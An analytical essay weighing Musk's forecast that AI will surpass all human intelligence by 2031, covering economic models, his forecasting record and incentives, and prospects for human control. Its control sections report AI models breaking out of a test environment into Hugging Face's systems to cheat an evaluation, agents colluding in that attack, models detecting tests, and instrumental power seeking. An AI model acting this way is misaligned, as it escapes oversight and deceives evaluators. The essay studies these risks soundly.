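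Earlier evidence pointed to smaller gains. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a 3.6 percent increase in productivity by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent, but only the experienced group became more productive.

### How many tasks AI would have to take over

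The dispute about bottlenecks is largely about one number, the elasticity of substitution. It measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. If it is zero, every product needs its inputs in fixed proportions. A bicycle, for example, needs one frame and two wheels, so extra wheels are useless without more frames.

Erdil and Besiroglu use this idea to calculate how much output rises if AI can do some tasks in practically unlimited amounts. If σ is the elasticity, below 1, and *f* is the share of tasks that AI cannot do, their formula simplifies to:

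increase in output = *f*^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

If AI automates 90 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. This assumes that all the people and machines no longer needed for the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. If none of them move, the exponent becomes −σ ÷ (1 − σ), and output rises only tenfold.

A doubling is much easier to reach. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labor in the American economy, while Demirer and colleagues found a value of 0.25 for AI and human work in software. The table shows what share of all tasks AI would have to take over to double output.

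| Elasticity of substitution | If people and machines move to the remaining tasks | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 9 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.45 | 32 percent | 57 percent |
| 0.25 | 41 percent | 88 percent |

The figures are rough, since they treat all tasks as equally important and AI as unlimited. But they show that severe bottlenecks alone would not rule out a doubling. If the economy resembles software development, AI and robots could double output by taking over two fifths of all tasks, provided all displaced workers quickly found other useful work. But a translator can't become a nurse in a few months, and many of a new nurse's tasks would require buildings and equipment that don't exist yet. Over five years, the true figure would probably lie between those in the two columns.

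The right-hand column also helps explain Musk's estimate for software. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no movement between tasks, a 20 to 30 percent increase in output corresponds to automating 42 to 54 percent of all tasks, which is plausible for an AI that can do all office work but nothing that requires hands. Doubling output would then require robots to do most of the physical work too, and 100 million robots could not do that for 8 billion people.

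### AI in the economic statistics so far

AI already shows up in economic statistics, mainly as spending. Companies are buying chips and building data centers, which has helped offset the damage from high oil prices in 2026. The IMF describes AI investment as a boost to demand, but says it remains to be seen whether AI will also raise productivity and so increase what the economy can supply (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*).

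Building a data center adds to output in the year of construction, even if the AI inside it never does anything useful. But construction can't double the economy by itself, because it uses workers and materials that could have produced something else. The IMF warns that investors could lose faith in AI's profits, in which case the spending would fall before any large gain in productivity.

The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, shows no sign of a boom in total output. The IMF expects it to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, less than a sixth of the rate the world economy would need to meet the forecast. The IMF lists strong productivity among the reasons for US growth, so AI may be contributing something.

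### Goods that become nearly free

Official statistics could miss part of what AI and robots produce, because they value goods at the prices people pay, and Musk expects many things to become almost free. Suppose an AI tutor that costs $10 a month replaces a human tutor who charged $500, and the pupil learns just as much. Nominal output falls by $490 a month. Real output should stay the same, because it is adjusted for the fall in price. But if statisticians treat the AI tutor as a new product, they may not record that fall, and real output will seem to shrink.

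The method of calculation can matter even more. If people spend a tenth of their money on AI services, and over five years these become a thousand times cheaper while people use a thousand times as much, with everything else unchanged, output rises about 100-fold measured at the old prices, when AI services were expensive, but 11 percent at the new prices. Statistical agencies in most rich countries update the prices every year and link the results. If the change is steady, output rises 3.7-fold under the European Union's method, which values each year's production at the previous year's prices. It rises 2.3-fold under the American method, which averages growth at the previous year's prices and growth at the current year's.

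All these calculations describe the same economy, so a judge should choose the method beforehand and name the agency whose figures will count. Linked yearly figures are the best choice because they are standard, avoid both extremes, and limit how much a single cheap product can add. If AI services fell to 1 percent of total spending, doubling their use within a year would add only about 1 percent to output.

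Household robots would be undercounted for another reason. Statistics on output include the work of a paid nanny but not the unpaid work of a parent. If a family buys a robot to look after a child, output includes the price of the robot but not the care it provides. Musk expects people to want robots for this kind of work. At $14,000 each, sales of 100 million household robots would add $1.4 trillion, about 1 percent of world output. The same robots would add much more to measured output if companies owned them and charged families by the hour.

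Government services cause a similar problem. Many countries value public schools and hospitals largely by what they cost to run, because nobody pays a market price for them. If AI let a hospital treat the same patients at half the cost, its measured output could fall.

Statistics can also overstate the value of having more of something. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. Counting titles would suggest a boom in publishing. Output statistics avoid this mistake because they count sales, which do not triple when the number of books does.

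These problems could explain a small shortfall in measured growth, but not a large one. If measured output grew by only 16 percent by 2031, the statistics would have to omit about $108 trillion a year for Musk to be right, equal to 84 percent of the 2026 world economy. If robots had doubled what the world makes, electricity use, freight and construction would also have grown far faster than usual. 虎嗅网 reports that Musk expects physical quantities such as power and tonnage to replace money as measures of wealth, and both are easy to check.

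## How much weight to give Musk's record and interests

About one in five of Musk's dated forecasts have come true on time, and since 2020 he has repeatedly predicted that AI would soon overtake people. He also owns large stakes in two companies whose share prices depend on investors believing such forecasts. His forecast therefore adds little to the evidence from other sources, though none of this shows that he is wrong about 2031.

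### Earlier forecasts for AI and robots

In July 2020, Musk told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He later predicted that AGI would arrive in 2029, then moved the date much closer in an April 2024 conversation with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported that he expected AI to be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 and smarter than all humans within five years. He gave AGI a little longer in the same conversation, "like within two years", according to Quartz. In a June 2025 talk to start-up founders, he said that superintelligence could arrive that year or the next, according to Founderboat's summary, *AI superintelligence, first principles thinking, and the future of civilization*.

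| Date of forecast | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Wrong |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Open |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence in five or six years | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than all humans | April 2029 | Open |
| December 2024 | AI smarter than all humans, "maybe" | 2027 or 2028 | Open |
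| June 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2026 | Not yet, with under a month left |

Few people would have called AI systems smarter than every human at the end of 2025. Musk didn't define "smarter", and the systems already knew more facts than any person, but they still had serious weaknesses. Boing Boing's *Mashable reviews Elon Musk’s unfulfilled 2025 promises* lists AGI among his failures for that year. Even in November 2026, OpenAI's agents were unreliable at research tasks of a few hours.

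In April 2024 Musk said AI would surpass all humans in five years, and in May 2026 he said five years again. His date therefore moved from April 2029 to May 2031, a delay of 25 months, which is also the time between the two forecasts. The date did not move steadily. In December 2024 he thought 2027 or 2028 was possible, and in January 2026 he said 2030 or 2031.

His date for AI to surpass any one person has moved more slowly. In 2020 he put it at July 2025 at the latest, and at Davos in January 2026 he put it at the end of 2026 or 2027. The date slipped by 1.5 to 2.5 years in 5.5 years, while the remaining wait shrank from five years to one or two. A forecaster who was too early about something that was in fact approaching would produce this pattern. But the wait he predicts for AI to surpass all humans has not shrunk, since it was five years in 2024 and still is.

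Musk's robot forecast has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2024, the founder of the AI company Midjourney predicted a billion humanoid robots in the 2040s. Musk replied, "Probably something like that, provided the foundations of civilization are stable" (Evans, 2024, *Elon Musk Backs Prediction of 1 Billion Humanoid Robots by 2040*). By May 2026 he thought a billion possible by 2031, at least nine years earlier, and in September he settled on 2036. It is reasonable to expect robots sooner as AI improves, but over the same period Tesla missed its own production targets for Optimus, which should have made him more cautious about how fast factories can build robots.

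### Self-driving cars

Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars are the best test of his judgment, because he has made many and the earliest are more than ten years old.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Teslas drive 90 percent of miles themselves within three years | Wrong |
| October 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | Wrong |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Wrong |
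| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Wrong: service began in June 2025 with about ten cars |
| April 2025 | Millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026 | About 2,000 robotaxis registered in Texas by 4 December |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous Teslas in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida |

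Tesla now runs a driverless taxi service. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August that the company seemed to have removed the last human supervisors from its cars in Austin. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that the service had driven a total of 380,000 driverless miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September.

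*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports that Tesla announced the figure on 2 December without making clear whether it includes supervised driving. Waymo, the market leader, had passed 200 million by August. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, while Waymo drove seven times as many as Tesla nationally. The cars Tesla sells to the public still need an attentive driver.

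Musk was much closer on when Tesla's robotaxi service would start than on how large it would be. In April 2020, he said Tesla could have robotaxis in some markets in 2021, and the service began three and a half years after that deadline. He also predicted a million robotaxis for 2020, and six years later Tesla has about 1,300. The fleet has grown roughly 100-fold in 17 months. If it somehow kept up that pace, it would reach a million around the end of 2028, eight years late.

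His forecast of 100 million humanoid robots is also about scale. Tesla showed a walking Optimus prototype in 2022, as he had predicted a year earlier, but that is weak evidence of when factories will build millions of robots.

### How often his forecasts come true

*Elon Musk Has Delivered on Few of His Hundreds of Public Business*, an analysis by Grind, Ewing and colleagues for The New York Times in June 2026, has the largest count. They reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments from 15 years and found 602 business goals with a deadline. According to NDTV, he met 19 percent on time and 35 percent late or not at all. Another 33 percent were impossible to verify, and 13 percent were not yet due. Of the goals with a clear result, he met about 35 percent on time.

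His record has worsened. The Daily Beast reports that he met nearly three quarters of the goals he set in 2015 but fewer than half of those he set in 2020. According to FlowingData (2026), he now makes more promises each year, but the number he keeps has hardly changed in five years. His record is better at SpaceX, where he met 32 percent of about 150 goals within a year of the deadline, and 19 percent more than a year late or not at all.

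In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and Travis M. checked 43 of Musk's predictions whose deadlines had passed, including some about society and the economy. Seven (16 percent) came true on time. Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the date he has a 50 percent chance of meeting, so half his predictions should be early and half late. By that standard, he is very overconfident.

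The authors concede that journalists may report Musk's failures more often than his successes, which would make the failures easier to find. They also note that a success rate of 16 percent could be good if the predictions were hard enough. Many of his predictions were hard, but a forecaster who knows that a goal is hard can choose a later date.

Hudson Labs (2026), an investment research company, lists 151 of Musk's predictions about Tesla. Of the 43 he made between February 2019 and the end of 2021 that have a clear result, 8 (19 percent) came true on time. The three counts overlap, so they are not independent, but their different methods gave similar results.

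### How to adjust his dates

A success rate shows how often Musk is late, but not by how much. Hudson Labs also gives the date when each event finally happened, which makes it possible to calculate a typical delay:

delay factor = actual wait ÷ predicted wait

A factor of 2 means that something he expected to take one year took two. The table covers events that he predicted between 2019 and 2021 and that were late. If he predicted an event several times, the table uses his earliest forecast.

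| Event | Date of forecast | Due | Happened | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla car insurance | April 2019 | May 2019 | August 2019 | 4.2 |
| Presentation on batteries | April 2019 | March 2020 | September 2020 | 1.5 |
| Factory near Berlin | July 2019 | End of 2021 | March 2022 | 1.1 |
| Cybertruck | November 2019 | End of 2021 | November 2023 | 1.9 |
| Model S Plaid | January 2020 | End of 2020 | June 2021 | 1.5 |
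| Subscription to self-driving software | April 2020 | End of 2020 | July 2021 | 1.8 |
| Robotaxi service | April 2020 | End of 2021 | June 2025 | 3.1 |
| Factory in Texas | October 2020 | End of 2021 | April 2022 | 1.2 |
| Model Y becomes the world's best-selling car | April 2021 | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | 1.6 |

The median factor is 1.6. Multiplying the AI forecast's five years by 1.6 gives eight, so AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence around May 2034. The mean factor is 2.0, which gives 2036, but the insurance and robotaxi forecasts account for much of the difference.

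This calculation leaves out six events from the same period that happened by the deadline, such as the start of production in Shanghai. It also leaves out at least five that still haven't happened, including a $25,000 self-driving car and a Tesla whose owner can sleep during the drive. Including all of them hardly changes the median, because the two groups nearly balance. But a delay factor alone isn't enough to judge his forecasts, because on this record about a quarter of the events he predicts still haven't happened five or more years later, and nobody can say whether they are late or will never happen.

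Some forecasts never come true, even late. SpaceX planned to land a spacecraft called Red Dragon on Mars in 2018 but canceled the project in 2017, according to Universe Magazine's *Chronicles of space promises*. The AI forecast, by contrast, doesn't depend on a single company's project. If AI keeps improving, it will probably surpass humanity at some point, so the forecast is more likely to come true late than never, unless governments or companies stop AI development.

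The slippage of his AI dates offers a cross-check. If a date slips by a fraction *s* of a year for every year that passes, the real wait is:

real wait = stated wait ÷ (1 − *s*)

Musk's predicted date for AI to surpass any one person has moved back 0.27 to 0.45 years for each year that passed. At that rate, the five-year wait until 2031 would become 7 to 9 years, ending between 2033 and 2035. But his date for AI to surpass all humans has moved back a full year per year since April 2024, and if that continued, the date would never arrive.

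These adjustments are rough because most of the data concern Tesla's products, and none of the nine late events was due more than two and a half years after the forecast. Longer forecasts are rarer, but in 2011 Musk said SpaceX could reach Mars in about ten years, or 15 to 20 in the worst case. Fifteen years have passed without a landing, so the delay factor for the ten-year estimate is already above 1.5.

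Greenberg and Travis M. conclude more simply that a prediction from someone who is right 16 percent of the time should not change anyone's mind very much. How much it should change depends on how often Musk would make the same prediction if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass humanity by 2031. If Musk would predict it 95 percent of the time when it was true and 90 percent of the time when it was false, his prediction should raise the reader's estimate to only 21 percent. These numbers are fair to him because he has predicted that AI would soon overtake people in most years since 2020.

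### What he stands to gain

The Forbes interview took place two days before SpaceX published the prospectus for its stock market listing in June. Musk held about 5 billion shares, worth roughly $700 billion at the expected valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). A 1 percent rise in the share price would make him about $7 billion richer. The Economist reported in July that SpaceX's value rose to $2.6 trillion in the days after trading began, then fell to $1.6 trillion.

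SpaceX bought xAI in February, and AI is now its most expensive business. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) shows that AI took $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending in 2025 but brought in $3.2 billion of its $18.7 billion in revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that Starlink, its satellite internet service, earned $1.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the AI and space divisions lost money. Investors who valued the group at $1.75 trillion needed to believe that AI would become far more valuable.

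Musk also profits if his competitors succeed. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI division.

His pay at SpaceX depends on even bolder goals. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that to receive a full award of 1 billion shares, he needs to raise the company's value to $7.5 trillion and establish a colony of a million people on Mars. Another award, of 300 million shares, requires data centers in space with 100 terawatts of power, about 200 times the average electricity use of the United States.

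Musk's pay at Tesla depends directly on robots. Shareholders approved his pay plan on 6 November 2025 with more than 75 percent of the votes cast. According to Meridian (2025), an executive pay consultancy, he can earn up to 12 percent of the company over ten years. For him to earn the full amount, Tesla must deliver a million robots and a million robotaxis, sign up 10 million subscribers for its self-driving software, and raise its yearly operating profit before depreciation from $13 billion to $400 billion. Its market value must also rise from about $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion, which would make his 12 percent worth about $1 trillion.

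Investors already expect much of this success, and Tesla's share price reflects it. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reported that Tesla's profit fell 43 percent to $787 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 22 cents a share. The shares closed at $386.47 that day, about 440 times a year's profit at that rate, while shares in ordinary carmakers often cost around ten times yearly profit. Investors are mostly paying for robots and self-driving cars that Tesla has yet to sell in large numbers, so a forecast of 100 million robots supports the share price.

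### Whether he makes forecasts to sell shares

Critics argue that Musk makes these forecasts to sell shares. A columnist in the Catalan newspaper Ara wrote in June that Musk's fortune depends on estimates of his companies' future, and that this explains why he makes so many predictions nobody asked for. *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, an openly hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that Tesla raised capital ten days after he promised a million robotaxis in 2019. Morris noted that xAI was seeking billions from investors when Musk moved his AGI date forward in April 2024.

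In 2018 Musk said he had secured the money to take Tesla private, and the US securities regulator charged him with misleading investors. He and Tesla settled for $40 million without admitting wrongdoing. But in 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over his self-driving forecasts, accepting that they were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for investors to rely on.

The timing of the forecasts does not prove he is insincere, because an executive who believed in robotaxis would also raise money to build them. In 2020, three years before he founded xAI, he predicted AI vastly smarter than humans, so that company cannot be the origin of his belief. But Tesla was already selling self-driving software by then.

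A stronger defense is that people with less to gain give similar dates. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, for example, want companies to slow down, yet they think AI could surpass people well before 2031. This defense supports only Musk's AI forecast, because even banks and market researchers expect far fewer robots than he does.

His supporters can also say he is usually right about the direction. Electric cars and reusable rockets succeeded after many experts doubted them, and driverless Teslas now carry passengers. In 2019 he defended himself by saying that he is sometimes late but gets it done, according to SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?*. Universe Magazine suggests that he uses deadlines to put pressure on his teams, and that SpaceX's Dragon capsule might have taken ten years without them. Even if unrealistic deadlines are good management, they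 are poor forecasts, and the 2031 claim is mainly about a date.

Musk seems to accept this trade-off. *Elon Musk Sure Made Lots of Predictions at Davos* quotes him saying it is better to be "an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right". That is hard to reconcile with his claim that he picks dates he has an even chance of meeting.

Musk also forecasts danger, which is some evidence that he believes what he says, because such warnings could put investors off. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI, and he told The Economist that the technology can move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because investors can also take a warning that AI could overpower humanity as a sign of how powerful it will be, and he launched xAI only months after signing the letter.

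The Economist said in July that Musk's predictions were worth taking seriously because he is doing more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future. It also said that his decision to look on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests", and that he can be stubborn about matters outside his expertise.

Influence makes a forecast more credible only where the forecaster controls the outcome. Musk can decide how many robot factories Tesla builds, so his plans for the next year or two are useful evidence. He has much less control over Chinese manufacturers, which make nearly all of today's humanoid robots, or over the growth of the world economy.

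## What would follow for human control if the forecast came true

Musk thinks people will probably no longer be in control in 2036, five years after his date for AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence. He compares people's future position to that of chimpanzees today. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that people could take back control from a far more capable AI. But it does not show that they must lose control, because that depends on what goals AI systems have and how much power people give them.

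### What Musk expects

In July, Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. According to *Elon Musk on AI*, he thought humans were unlikely to stay in control, because it is "hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, he called it "an exercise in vanity" to think that he himself could control an AI vastly smarter than he is.

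Musk told Isaacson much the same. In 虎嗅网's translation, he says that people will be unable to give orders to a system a thousand or a million times as capable as they are, but that it may not care to rule them. He expects AI to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees, by marking out a reserve for them and then leaving them alone. In another Chinese translation, he adds that emotionally he would like humans always to keep control. A Chinese news report dates the recording to 6 August, less than three weeks after the Economist interview.

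According to the same report, Musk doubts that people could control digital intelligence once it totals a million times all biological intelligence. At the tenfold yearly improvement he described in January, AI would reach that point six years after matching humanity, in about 2037. By his numbers, then, the forecast would come true several years before people lost control.

Musk considers "incredible abundance for all" the most likely outcome, and doubts that people should press a stop button even if they had one. He recommends Iain Banks's Culture novels as a picture of this future. In them, superintelligent machines called Minds look after a rich and peaceful society. When Minton Beddoes objected that the humans in the novels have little agency, Musk said they have it "in their small way". She reminded him that about ten years earlier he had expected people to be like pet Labradors at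 best, and he replied that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures".

Musk no longer puts a number on the danger. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted him as seeing a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad". Minton Beddoes asked him twice whether he still saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that robots would wipe out humanity. The first time, he said the risk was "not zero", and the second time, he talked about the eventual death of the universe. According to the summary attached to *Elon Musk on AI*, he stood by the figure, but he does not repeat it in the transcript.

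Musk had accepted the risk before these interviews. In July 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that he would want to be there to see it even if AI turned out badly.

### Testing the chimpanzee argument

Musk's argument has three steps:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, by a wider margin than people exceed chimpanzees.
2. When one group is far more intelligent than another, it ends up in charge.
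3. AI will therefore be in charge of people.

The first step is a stronger version of Musk's forecast. The second step is the weak one, because it generalizes from a single case and leaves out how people came to dominate chimpanzees.

People have power over other animals because they are intelligent and because they spent thousands of years accumulating tools, weapons, farms and governments. A man without any of these cannot give orders to a chimpanzee, which is much stronger than he is. AI systems start without such resources, since people own the data centers, power stations and factories. Musk's robots could change that. He describes a robot as the hands of a large AI model that manages it from elsewhere, so 100 million robots could give a few models enormous physical power. But people could instead build robots that accept only local instructions or that anyone nearby can switch off.

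The comparison also assumes that AI will have goals of its own. Chimpanzees had no influence over what humans want, whereas developers train AI systems and can test them before giving them any responsibility. This is the most important difference between the two cases, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI will share its developers' goals. Training rewards good behavior, and an AI might behave well because it shares those goals or because good behavior earns a high score. Its behavior can look the same in either case until it faces a situation where the developers' goals conflict with earning a high score.

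An AI could also seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, describes a small example. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

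A third assumption is that AI will act as one group. Musk's forecast adds up the intelligence of systems that belong to rival companies and do unrelated work for millions of users, so a large total does not mean that they share a purpose. The citizens of any country have far more combined intelligence than their government, yet it still rules them. However, AI agents may find it easier than citizens to act together. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack.

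People also often control others more able than themselves. Generals obey ministers who know much less about war, and shareholders dismiss brilliant executives. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has pointed to babies, who get what they need from far more intelligent parents. But generals and executives obey partly because they need their salaries, fear punishment, and have colleagues clever enough to catch them. None of that would restrain an AI that outclassed everyone. People would then be more like babies, who depend entirely on their parents caring about them, so the AI's goals would matter most.

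Musk once drew a darker conclusion from the same comparison. In an older interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans had pushed the other primates into very small habitats, and warned that machines could do the same to people. That is closer to what happened to chimpanzees, which are endangered mainly because people hunt them, spread diseases to them and clear their forests. Most of those people had nothing against chimpanzees. An AI that did not care about people could therefore be very dangerous, even if it had no wish to rule them.

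### Whether people could keep control

The best argument for expecting a loss of control is that people would gradually hand authority to AI, without any rebellion on its part. If AI makes better and faster decisions than people, a company that waits for human approval will lose business to one that doesn't, and an army that waits may lose battles. Each decision to hand over more authority would be sensible by itself. After some years, nobody would understand the systems well enough to notice that their goals were wrong, and nobody could run a hospital or power grid without them.

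Those who hold this view also doubt that there is enough time to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, which means giving it goals that fit human interests. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If Musk is right about 2031, there will not be enough time for this unless someone slows development.

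The best opposing argument is that people can control a system without outthinking it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Computers, for example, can verify proofs that no mathematician could have discovered. People can also use AI systems they trust to watch more capable ones, keeping the gap between supervisor and supervised small. And they can refuse to give any AI authority over weapons, large sums of money or its own training. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the power people give to AI matters more than its intelligence.

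Amodei (2026) holds a version of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it.

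Optimists and pessimists both assume that people could keep control or give it away, but they disagree about whether competitors would stick to limits that cost them money. The optimists are convincing about what a careful developer could do, but much less convincing about what the least careful one would do. The pessimists may underestimate how strongly governments and companies would react to serious incidents. The chimpanzee comparison cannot settle the disagreement, because chimpanzees never got to decide how much power to give humans.

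How much control people would have in 2031 also depends on in what sense the forecast came true. If AI exceeded all human brains in computing power, that alone would imply nothing about human control. If AI did more skilled work than all people together, people would depend on it heavily but could still check samples of its work. If it were better than the best human at everything, people could supervise it only with the help of other AI systems.

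### Musk's proposals

Although Musk thinks nobody can stop AI, he has suggested ways to make it safer. He wants the leading AI companies to hold a call every week or every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Before a company releases a much more capable model, its competitors would get a week or two to test it. If they found a danger that the developer refused to fix, they would tell the government, which could restrict the model. The Economist reports that he would include Chinese companies and have the testers alert both the American and Chinese governments.

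Musk's main argument is that competitors have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, while few officials understand the technology well enough. As a precedent, he says Amazon noticed the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model and called the White House. He also compares the plan to the American film industry's practice of rating its own films.

The proposal would go beyond current practice. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not show each other unreleased models. Musk's xAI is not a member. He seems unsure whether he would work with OpenAI. In July he said of Altman that "if we have to talk, we'll talk", but in the conversation recorded in August he thought it would be hard to include Altman.

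Competitors could abuse such reviews by exaggerating dangers to delay a rival, or go easy on each other to avoid the same treatment. More seriously, the reviews would come too late, because a company can use a new model for months before releasing it. Musk told The Economist that Anthropic had Mythos ready in February and certainly had something much better by July. The Hugging Face attack began during an internal test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers catastrophic harm from misaligned AI more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use. Reviews before release would be more useful against misuse, such as Musk's example of someone building a nuclear weapon with a model's help.

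Musk also proposes training AI to seek the truth and be curious. He illustrates the need for truth-seeking with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has to take the astronauts to their destination while hiding the mission's purpose from them, and decides to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that developers should never force an AI to lie or to believe contradictory things. He expects a curious AI to protect people because it would find a humanity that spreads to other planets more interesting than a universe without humans. According to 虎嗅网, he also worries that an AI trained on too many stories about machines destroying humanity might become hostile too.

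Honesty would help, because people can supervise an AI much more easily if it truthfully reports what it is doing. But an AI could have accurate beliefs and still want something harmful. Curiosity is an even weaker safeguard. Scientists find mice interesting, and they keep them in cages and dissect them. An AI that was only curious about people might want to run experiments on them, or might lose interest once it had learned enough. Musk says he also wants AI to care about humanity and want people to be happy. That goal would protect people far better than curiosity, but someone would have to find out whether the AI had it.

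### How well anyone can check an AI's goals

Developers cannot yet do this reliably. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" in its August risk report, up from "very low" in the previous one. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may detect tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

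METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

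METR was reassured mainly by the models' limited abilities. If Musk's forecast came true, AI would exceed all human intelligence and no longer have those limits. Safety would then depend on the safeguards and training that METR did not find convincing.

The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their text but removed nothing. Anthropic gave METR more access for the heavily redacted November study, but said it had to remove details that could help other developers move faster. Such secrecy may slow the race but reduce outside scrutiny.

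### Those who think people can still choose

Musk says he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, which is true of any one person. EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026) describes the people building AI as feeling trapped in a race that none of them can pause. But Musk's history suggests that individual choices can matter. He says he helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and unintentionally sped up AI development, partly because some of its staff left to found Anthropic. If a few people's decisions could speed AI up, other decisions might slow it down, and Musk's plan to let governments restrict dangerous models makes sense only if that is possible.

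Amodei agrees with Musk that a complete halt is infeasible, and also thinks it undesirable, but he believes companies can slow down. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators based at the companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself.

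The delay shows that a leading company can choose to wait, but its direct effect is tiny. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because research continues in the meantime. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham treats control as a matter for policy, whereas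 Musk expects people to lose it whatever they agree. The compact is still a proposal, and it would do little to keep humans in control unless inspectors could tell whether countries were complying.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

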